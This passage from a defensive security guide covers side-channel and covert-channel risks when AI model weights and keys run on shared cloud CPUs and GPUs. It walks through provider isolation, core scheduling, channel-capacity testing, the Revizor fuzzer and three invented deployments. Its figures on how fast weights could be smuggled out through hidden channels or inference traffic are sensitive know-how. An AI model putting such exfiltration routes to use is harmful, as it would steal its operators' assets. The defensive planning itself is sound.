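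The slowdown researchers measured from Intel's optional setting against Spectre v4 rose from 8% in 2018 to 34% in 2022, possibly because newer chips implement the setting more completely. Randal (2023) complains in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* that the older defences remain the most popular, even though newer proposals protect more and slow programs less.

Secrecy about chip designs adds to the problem. Researchers can modify an open RISC-V core, but they can't add STT to an Intel processor and measure the result. A published contract would oblige a vendor to reveal some of how its chips work, and to keep the same guarantees in later generations or explain any change. Vendors have obvious commercial reasons to avoid this, although none of the papers reports asking them.

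New hardware also takes a long time to reach a data centre. Randal expects that turning one of these designs into a server chip would take several years. Operators then keep their old machines for years more, as L1TF Reloaded showed. Firmware fixes can also be slow to arrive. The Hacker News reports that AMD's fixes for Mior and Skyfall, two attacks on its confidential VMs, are dated August 2026, but AMD planned to send server makers the full platform firmware only in November and December.

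Finally, vendors doubt that anyone uses these attacks, as Intel did in its reply to TONTOU. The customers who most need secure speculation are a small part of the market, and they are more likely to get it if they ask for it together when they buy hardware. Operators buying servers this year have to plan without secure speculation.

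## Deciding what to share and testing what still leaks

An operator can decide what to share in eight steps. Software fixes come before separation because they usually cost less. The limit on outgoing traffic comes after separation because a channel between tenants bypasses that limit.

| Step | Choices | Cost | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List what the job shares | Inspect the machine; ask the provider | Staff time | A test finds a shared part that is not on the list |
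| 2. Assign each known leak to a layer | Use the five sorting questions | Staff time | A leak has nobody responsible for fixing it |
| 3. Apply software fixes | Kernel, microcode, driver, the program itself | Often a few percent of speed; 30% or more for full compiler hardening | Linux reports "Vulnerable", or a server misses an update |
| 4. Separate tenants where software ends | By core, CPU socket, GPU or server | Idle hardware | The scheduler's log shows two tenants on one unit |
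| 5. Move keys off shared machines | Key server, enclave, hardware key store | Slower start-up, another service to run | A search of host memory finds a long-lived key |
| 6. Cap outgoing traffic | Per server, per user, in total | Delays for legitimate users | Outgoing data grows but the workload doesn't |
| 7. Measure what still leaks | Known sender and receiver; a fuzzer | Days of machine time | The test misses a channel that the operator opened on purpose |
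| 8. Repeat after changes | New chips, drivers, firmware or placement rules | The earlier steps again | A server runs a version nobody has tested |

### What the large clouds share between customers

The first step is hardest on rented machines, where the provider decides which customers share a machine. AWS publishes the most detail about this. On its fixed-performance machines, cores and memory are reserved for one customer for as long as the virtual machine stays on the host. Burstable types such as T3 are cheaper because customers can take turns on a core. AWS clears the core's state at each switch, but some processors lack the instructions to clear all of it, so an operator with weights or keys to protect should avoid these types.

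Smaller AWS machines may also share an L3 cache. AWS describes this sharing as "non-simultaneous", but that doesn't rule out Prime+Probe, which works because one tenant's data replaces another's. A customer can read the cache layout from inside the virtual machine and choose a size large enough to have an L3 cache to itself. On a typical two-socket Intel server, half the largest size is enough.

Azure runs on Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor. Hyper-V's core scheduler gives a virtual machine exclusive use of a physical core while it runs there (Microsoft, 2018). Google Cloud also used core scheduling on the older servers that Hertogh and colleagues attacked.

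All three providers take responsibility for the boundary between virtual machines and leave anything inside a virtual machine to the customer. Google's *Product Status* page on L1TF warned in 2018 that containers from different customers on one Kubernetes node might be able to read each other's memory. Microsoft's *Guidance for mitigating silicon based micro-architectural and speculative execution side-channel vulnerabilities* tells customers who run untrusted code in a Linux virtual machine to turn SMT off. An operator who rents virtual machines and runs several teams' containers in them therefore has to handle the leaks between those teams.

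On the same page, Google said that the boundary between customers was protected against known attacks. L1TF Reloaded crossed that boundary seven years later, so operators should record the date of any assurance a provider gives.

Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes a small part of the hypervisor on AWS's Graviton5 machines, with a mathematical proof that it keeps one virtual machine's data from another. The proof is good evidence against bugs in the verified code, but it assumes that the hardware is correct, so it would not cover a processor flaw like L1TF.

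The providers' side-channel documents cover CPUs in much more detail than GPUs. According to AWSInsider (2024), AWS says its employees cannot access data that customers send to a GPU, but this assurance does not address access by other customers. Azure's A10 vGPU machines share a GPU between virtual machines. A customer should ask the provider in writing whether anyone else uses the same GPU, NVLink network or PCIe switch.

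### What it costs to keep tenants apart

Linux's core scheduling gives each trusted group of programs a tag, and only programs with matching tags may share a core. A hardware thread stays idle if no program with a matching tag is ready, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Core Scheduling* page.

Suppose a machine has four cores with two threads each. One tenant has five programs ready to run and another has three. Under core scheduling, the second tenant's programs take up two cores and leave one thread idle, while one of the first tenant's programs has to wait. If a machine has only enough work for half its threads, core scheduling can be slower than turning SMT off, because every program could have its own core.

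Core scheduling can also fail silently. Linux lets all untagged programs share a core, so an operator who enables the feature but forgets the tags gets no protection. Programs inherit the tag of the process that started them, so the container launcher is a good place to set it. Even with correct tags, a program on one of a core's threads can still attack the kernel running on the other.

**Turning SMT off** closes that gap. In a talk, Faggioli (2019) put the usual benefit of SMT at no more than 30%, so losing all of it would cut throughput by up to 23%. Some programs would run faster, and a host that mostly waits for its GPUs may lose very little speed. Cloud customers don't get a discount for the unused threads. In an example from Google Cloud's *Set the number of threads per core*, a customer who reduces a machine from eight virtual CPUs to four still pays the full price.

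**Dedicated hosts** keep other customers off the server. The customer pays for the whole server, so one who needs only 12 of its 96 virtual CPUs pays for eight times what they use. Filling the rest with their own less secure jobs saves money but puts untrusted jobs back on the same server. At AWS and Google, dedicated hosts use the same hardware and software as shared ones, so any side channels in the processor remain.

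A middle course is to give every tenant its own cores and run the hypervisor on others. Castes and Baumann (2024) call this core gapping in *Sharing is leaking*. They reviewed more than 30 processor flaws published since 2018 and found only one leak between cores, CrossTalk, that was serious enough for a vendor advisory and a fix by cloud providers. It involved a buffer that several cores shared.

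This is strong evidence for separating tenants by core, although it counts only published attacks. Moving the hypervisor off the tenants' cores also matters, because L1TF Reloaded worked between a guest and a hypervisor on the same core. Castes and Baumann's prototype for confidential VMs on Arm performed about as well as ordinary virtual machines. It doesn't stop leaks through the L3 cache or power use, which need other defences, and operators can't yet buy it as a standard cloud option.

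### Keys and outgoing traffic

A long-lived key should never be in the memory of a shared host. AWS offers Nitro Enclaves, which are small, separate virtual machines that take at least one full core and some memory from the customer's main virtual machine. AWS says an enclave shares neither cores nor memory with that machine. But the enclave is still on the same server, so it may share an L3 cache with other customers.

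A safer choice is to decrypt the weights on an unshared machine and send them to the GPU server over an encrypted connection. The only key on the GPU server is then a session key, which is useless after the transfer unless a thief has also recorded the traffic. At 10 GB per second, sending 1 TB takes 100 seconds. The unshared machine becomes a valuable target and needs at least as much protection as the servers it supplies.

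The limit on outgoing data has to cover logs, backups and software reports as well as the job's results. If administrators keep granting exceptions, the operator should add them up and recalculate how long a theft would take.

### Measuring a known channel

To test a known channel, the operator sets up two accounts and places their jobs as real neighbours' jobs would be placed. One job sends a random list of bits through the channel and the other tries to receive it. The operator then compares the bits sent with the bits received.

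If the sender transmits $R$ bits per second and the receiver gets a fraction $p$ of them wrong, the capacity in bits per second is

$$C = R\,(1 - H(p)), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$H(p)$ is the binary entropy, the amount of information lost to errors per bit. It is 0 when every bit arrives correctly and 1 when half are wrong, because the receiver could then do equally well by tossing a coin.

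The counter-based channel in PAGE404 sent 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors. $H(0.015)$ is about 0.112, so the capacity is 8,500 × 0.888, or about 7,500 bits per second. The faster version sent 15,500 bits per second with 5% errors, which gives a capacity of about 11,100 bits per second. A test should therefore try higher speeds even after errors appear.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that 0s and 1s go wrong equally often. If errors come in bursts, or affect mostly 1s, the true capacity is higher. Missing or extra bits misalign the two lists and need a different calculation.

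Operators can reuse some existing tests. Nazaraliyev and colleagues have published their code, and both AWS and Google used the code from Hertogh and colleagues to reproduce L1TF Reloaded on their own clouds. Anyone testing a rented machine should first get the provider's permission and use a dedicated host, as Hertogh's team did, to avoid exposing other customers' data.

Whether a measured capacity is acceptable depends on the asset and on how long the tenants share hardware. These are the capacities at which each asset would leak in 30 days.

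| Asset | Capacity needed |
|---|---|
| 32-byte key | 0.0001 bits/s |
| 50 MB adapter | 154 bits/s |
| 63 GB reduced copy of a 1 TB model | 194,000 bits/s |

A test can easily detect a channel fast enough to leak a large copy of the weights, and can usually detect one fast enough to leak an adapter. No practical test can show that a channel is too slow to leak a key. Operators can therefore use tests to help decide whether to share a machine that holds weights, but they have to keep keys off shared machines.

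### Searching for unknown leaks

A fuzzer is a program that tests a system with many random inputs. Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2021) built Revizor, a fuzzer that checks a CPU against a hardware-software contract.

1. Revizor generates a short random program and several random inputs.
2. It runs them in an emulator, which records what the contract allows an attacker to see.
3. It runs them on the real processor and records the changes in the L1 data cache.
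4. If two inputs look the same in the emulator but different on the processor, the chip may have leaked something that the contract forbids.

On Intel processors, Revizor found Spectre, MDS and several new variants automatically, without a description of any attack. It doesn't need the chip's design, so a buyer can use it on commercial processors. But it relies on performance counters, which a tenant in a virtual machine often can't use. It also tests only CPUs, so operators still have to test GPUs one channel at a time.

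Revizor can miss leaks because it observes only the L1 data cache. It doesn't detect a difference in the TLB or in the use of an arithmetic unit unless that difference also changes the cache. *Hide and Seek with Spectres* (2023) explains that Revizor flushes the caches and some buffers before each run but can only partially reset the processor's hidden state. Revizor can also miss leaks that appear only when earlier programs have left a predictor in a particular state, because random programs may never produce that state.

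### Why finding nothing proves little

A test may be too short to reveal a leak. Suppose a channel sends 8,500 bits per second and the receiver gets 49% of them wrong. In a test of 10,000 bits, which takes just over a second, the receiver makes about 4,900 errors instead of the 5,000 expected from guessing. Chance often moves that count by 50, so the tester could easily dismiss the difference. Yet the channel still has a capacity of about 2.5 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in under two minutes. A test of a million bits takes two minutes and would reveal the channel clearly.

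Testing on an idle machine can also miss leaks. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that the GH200's page counters keep their values after a program ends if another program is still using the GPU. If the GPU is idle, the driver resets all the counters when the next program starts. A test on an idle machine would therefore show no counts passing from one program to the next, even though they would on a shared machine.

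Some channels work only part of the time. PAGE404's driver channel worked in about half of all runs, so one test has an even chance of missing it. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten tests all miss it is about one in a thousand.

The operator can catch a broken test by first running it where a leak is known to exist, such as between two programs on a GPU without MIG. If the test misses that leak, a clean result elsewhere can't be trusted. Even a working test covers only the channels people have thought of, and an attacker may build a better receiver, so the measured capacity is a minimum. If no leak of an asset is acceptable, the operator has to remove the shared component.

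### When to repeat the procedure

An operator should repeat at least the relevant tests whenever the processor, GPU, driver, firmware, kernel or placement rules change. A new GPU can remove one leak and introduce another, as the H100 did under MIG.

Providers can also change a host without their customers noticing. In July 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* disclosed a flaw that could let one virtual machine take over the physical server. Google patched its hosts while they were running, and customers didn't have to do anything, so those who didn't follow the bulletins would not have known that the hosts had changed. The flaw was not a side channel, but an operator deciding whether to share a host has to consider that kind of risk too.

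The three deployments below are invented.

### Frontier weights on a dedicated cluster

A laboratory keeps a 1 TB model on its own servers. Other teams want to run experiments on those servers at night, when many GPUs are idle.

The laboratory should refuse to let other teams run experiments on the idle GPUs. An attacker could use any team's account to get onto the servers, and code inside the model's job would have another job nearby to send data to. Running the experiments on whole servers after removing the weights would be safer, but an experiment that altered the firmware could still affect the weights when they were loaded again the next morning. Leaving the GPUs idle is wasteful, but losing the model would be much worse.

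The weight servers should run only approved software and keep their long-lived keys in hardware that the host can't read. At RAND's example limit of 400 KB per hour, sending out the 63 GB copy would take 18 years.

With no other tenants, most of the remaining risk comes from people. Staff can misuse their access, intruders can attach probes, and reviewers can approve a poisoned update. Even with the limit on outgoing data, a malicious program could send out a credential in under a second, so credentials should expire quickly.

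### Inference on rented whole servers

A company serves its own 70-billion-parameter model, which takes up 140 GB, from ten rented eight-GPU servers. Its customers send only text and can't run code on the servers.

Renting whole servers is a reasonable choice. No other tenant runs on the same CPUs or GPUs, so the company can leave SMT on and doesn't need core scheduling. It should still give each of its customers a separate prompt cache and confirm that nobody else uses its NVLink network.

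The provider's administrators are now the main concern. The company should turn on confidential computing and release the key that decrypts the model weights only to attested machines that the provider confirms it owns. If confidential computing slows replies too much, the company has to decide whether it trusts the provider enough to turn it off.

A strict limit on outgoing data would not work here. If each server produces 1,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, the ten servers send 40 KB per second and would use up RAND's hourly limit in ten seconds. A malicious program that hid stolen data in 5% of this traffic could send out a 4-bit copy of the model, about 35 GB, in nearly seven months. The company can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by checking its software carefully and monitoring replies for unusual content. Technicians with physical access also remain a threat.

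### A small adapter on a MIG slice

A small firm runs a public model with its own 50 MB adapter on one MIG slice of an H100. Strangers use the other slices. The job has ordinary internet access, and replacing the adapter would cost about $50,000.

The firm can accept the MIG slice. No published attack has recovered weights by observing a MIG neighbour, and the base model is public anyway. A malicious program could use the memory-barrier channel to send the adapter out in about three days, but as long as the job has open internet access, it could do the same over the internet in seconds, so MIG's covert channels add almost nothing to the risk.

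If the slice costs $400 a month and a whole GPU costs $2,200, renting the whole GPU costs an extra $21,600 a year. For an adapter worth $50,000, the extra expense is justified only if sharing adds more than a 43% chance of theft each year, which is very unlikely. For an adapter worth $5 million, the threshold is 0.43%. Nobody has the data to rule out a risk that small, so the owner of the more valuable adapter should rent the whole GPU and restrict the job's network access.

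The firm should choose a provider that puts each tenant in a virtual machine, because tenants in containers share a kernel and are exposed to attacks such as Branch Target Reuse. It should also keep long-lived credentials off the host. Other tenants on the host may still learn which base model the firm runs, when it is busy and roughly how long its replies are. A new flaw in the host's processor or hypervisor could expose the adapter itself, and the firm would depend on the provider to fix it quickly.
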